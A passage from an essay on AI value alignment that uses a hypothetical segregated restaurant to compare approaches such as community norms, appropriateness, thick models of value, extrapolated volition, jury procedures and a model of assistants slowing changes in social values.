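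If 90 of the 100 preferred the back room to everything else, both methods would choose it. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, argues that popularity does not make a discriminatory policy just, and that people's preferences may have adapted to oppressive conditions. Some members of the minority may have learned to prefer the back room because nobody stares at them there. Neuman therefore treats preferences as evidence about how an AI should behave, not as the final standard. He also recognizes that this is politically difficult, since people may accuse a model that resists a common prejudice of failing to represent human values.

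### Following the community's own standards

Hadfield thinks that people's judgments about what is acceptable come from the groups they live in, which keep revising those judgments through gossip, argument, courts and legislatures. She therefore thinks that collecting individuals' preferences is the wrong way to start. She wants AI systems to be able to enter an unfamiliar community and work out what it allows, as a human newcomer can. In her example, a worker earns a dollar for each box she carries across a room. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, although nobody mentioned vases, because she can imagine what her employer, a court or her neighbours would say if she broke it. A robot that had learned only to move boxes would knock the vase over.

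In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) reject the idea that a society has a hidden shared goal for an AI to discover. They argue that people can disagree about fundamental values and still live together, because they have laws, manners and other means of settling conflicts. An AI should therefore do what is appropriate in each setting, as shown by what people approve and disapprove of. For instance, swearing can be appropriate for a comedy-writing assistant but not for one in a kindergarten.

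Both proposals have the advantage of not requiring a population to have a collective will. An AI can learn what people expect of one another even if the population as a whole does not qualify as an agent.

In the restaurant, though, an assistant that understands the town's norms will predict that customers will punish the owner for seating the family at the front. By local standards, the back room is appropriate. Leibo and colleagues admit that "appropriate" does not mean "morally good", and cite slavery as a practice that people once considered appropriate. They also point out that good manners can discourage the political conversations in which people would discover how unpopular their regime is.

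When someone in the audience asked Hadfield about social institutions such as religion, she acknowledged that there are many terrible value systems and said "that's the human problem". She thinks it is undemocratic for researchers to decide which values are good and put them into machines, and that it would not work reliably. Her objection has some merit, because a developer confident enough to overrule this town may be wrong about the next one. The community's standards may also include more than its customs. If national law forbids segregated seating, an assistant that follows courts and legislatures as well as customers has a good reason to seat the family at the front.

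But the law has often supported this kind of custom, as it did under slavery and apartheid. Hadfield's answer is weakest in such cases, because the assistant would help enforce the custom. Before the assistant arrived, a sympathetic owner could seat a family by the window on a quiet evening. If one system takes the bookings for every restaurant and never makes an exception, the custom becomes stricter than it was when only people enforced it.

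The assistant still needs to know about the custom even if it should not enforce it. It might have to warn the family that other customers could be hostile, or tell an owner what he risks. An AI needs to understand a community's standards well to treat people decently, but that understanding does not determine whose side it should take.

### Reasons and imagined wishes

An assistant could look for the reasons behind the custom. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that people's observed choices reflect addiction, fashion and social pressure as well as their values. A record of someone putting her career before her family, for example, cannot show whether she is ambitious or under pressure. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which would represent why people care about something and how their values support one another. It calls for institutions such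 as companies and markets to use these models too, because an AI that serves a company perfectly can still harm people if the company's goals are bad.

Such a system might find that most owners care about hospitality and use the back room only because they fear losing customers. It could then identify a conflict between the custom and the owners' values. Edelman and colleagues also want to distinguish a change that people would endorse on reflection from one that results from manipulation or drift. Their example is the rejection of slavery, which looks like an arbitrary switch between rankings in a bare list of preferences. A record of people's reasons could show why it was progress.

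The proposal helps most where people go along with an injustice that conflicts with their own values. It helps less with an owner who sincerely believes in racial hierarchy and can give his reasons. Edelman and colleagues compare their models to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without determining what anyone says. If the models limit only the form of a value, his belief may count as one. If they exclude it because most people would not recognise it as legitimate, the result depends on which people one asks. Edelman and colleagues also acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

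Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed in 2004 that a superintelligent AI should aim at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" rather than people's present values. As Leibo and colleagues quote him, this is what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It includes only the wishes on which people would then agree.

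This proposal is the most likely to condemn the back room, however popular it is, because people who knew what it was like to sit there and had thought about it for long enough might well reject it. The proposal also comes closest to taking a collective will as its guide, but that will is hypothetical. Nobody in the town has it yet, so the assistant cannot find it by watching them eat. It would have to predict what they would think after changes that none of them has gone through, and nobody could easily check its prediction.

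Leibo and colleagues doubt there would be much agreement to find. They object that Yudkowsky's idea treats all moral disagreements as due to misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that people's better selves would reject. In one of Yudkowsky's thought experiments, religious fundamentalists and an atheist each come to see that they should not impose their morality on a superintelligent AI. But real fundamentalists and atheists might think for a thousand years and still disagree. The objection seems right as a warning against assuming agreement, but it does not show that the townspeople would disagree about the back room.

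### Asking a jury

A town can also be asked, as Sweden was. In the abstract of *Alignment is social*, a talk she gave at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, Hadfield says she wants "true jury procedures" through which the public can oversee the behaviour of AI models. She has in mind something like a court's jury, in which twelve ordinary people judge whether an action is acceptable, and she is interested in how to do this on a large scale.

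A jury has several advantages over an observer. It can hear from the family as well as the owner, and it can vote in secret. It can also answer new questions, such as who owns the water in a cloud, which people's acceptance of property did not settle. Its verdict is an organised group's decision rather than an inference from what people have put up with.

But the jury decides, and its members may share the town's prejudices. If the minority makes up a tenth of the town and an official draws each jury of twelve at random from the residents, about 28 percent of juries (0.9 to the power of 12) would have no minority members, and so nobody who had ever sat in the back room. The town could reserve seats for the minority or let a higher court overturn verdicts that violate basic rights, but it would then rely on a view about justice that did not come from the jury.

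Asking people therefore seems the best of these ways to find out what they want, but it does not protect a minority by itself. The assistant also needs some limit on what it will do to people even when their neighbours approve.

### When the custom begins to change

Suppose some owners start seating everyone together. Half of the town's customers now avoid restaurants that use the back room, and the other half avoid those that don't. An assistant that learned from feedback collected five years ago will keep recommending the back room. One that predicts punishment will predict that the owner gets punished either way. Hadfield's approach at least requires the assistant to keep learning. She mentions how quickly mask rules changed during the COVID-19 pandemic, and says that no system could learn such rules once and then stop.

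Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use a mathematical model to show how an AI that follows people's values could slow down such changes. In the model, conditions in society keep changing, and people gradually adjust their values to fit them. Each person has an AI assistant that keeps a picture of her values, based on what they have been so far, and its influence pulls her back towards this picture. If conditions change at a steady speed, her values end up a fixed number of time steps behind:

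*delay = (1 / w) × (1 + a / r)*

Here *w* is how strongly she adjusts to new conditions, *a* is how strongly the assistant pulls her back, and *r* is how quickly it updates its picture of her. With *w* = 0.05 and no assistant, she is 20 steps behind. With *a* and *r* both at 0.1, the paper's standard settings, she is 40 steps behind. From there, making the assistant's pull four times as strong increases the delay to 100 steps, while making it update four times as fast instead reduces the delay to 25.

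She may not notice the delay, because the assistant agrees with her. The paper calls this a "trust trap". In one of its simulations, conditions changed suddenly, and users whose assistants strongly influenced them stayed stuck with outdated values and kept relying on those assistants.

Institutions can slow down as well. In an extended version of the model, they move towards the values people currently hold. If they do so as strongly as people adjust to new conditions, a society without assistants changes at half the speed that outside events alone would produce. With assistants, it changes at a third of that outside speed when *a* equals *r*, and at a sixth when *a* is four times *r*. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation", because assistants hold back people, who in turn hold back their institutions.

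Their remedy is an assistant that reduces its influence when the user's values no longer suit her conditions, and that updates its picture of her faster. But the assistant would need to know which values suit the new conditions, and the model assumes that there is a right answer. In the model, the values that suit someone are the ones that are rewarded in her society. In the town's first hundred years, a resident who wanted to seat everyone together would have counted as poorly adapted. They recognise this problem, and say that resisting a society can sometimes be a moral necessity. Their results also follow from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of real users. The results give good reason to worry about assistants that hold people to their past values, but they do not show which changes an assistant should support.

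### An assistant that keeps the custom going

An AI could help maintain a custom just by repeatedly describing it, without changing anyone's values. On Searle's view, people help keep a status in existence by representing it as real. An assistant that tells every new owner in town that the minority sits in the back room does the same thing on a larger scale. New owners comply, and the assistant may take the added compliance as confirmation.

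This could happen even if nobody believed in the custom. Suppose an assistant in Riyadh in 2017 had seen how few wives worked outside the home and had told husbands that their neighbours disapproved of wives having such jobs. It would have reinforced the husbands' mistake about one another's views. An assistant that reported people's anonymous answers could have helped correct that mistake. So it matters whether an AI says "people here do this", "people here will punish you if you don't" or "people here want this". Purchases, seating plans and other compliance can support the first statement, and observed punishment can support the second. To make the third, the AI would need to have asked people in a way that let them answer honestly.

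Careful wording does not entirely solve the problem, because true advice can also keep people stuck. If each of the merchants stuck with the old unit of weight asked an AI which unit to use tomorrow, the best answer for each would be the old one. By giving them all this advice, the AI would help keep the port on a unit that nobody likes.

The AI could instead tell every merchant to switch to the newer unit on Monday, and if they trusted one another to follow the advice, they would all be better off. But the AI would be deciding how the port trades, and the merchants did not give it that authority by using the old unit or even by asking for its advice. It could ask them to vote on the change first.
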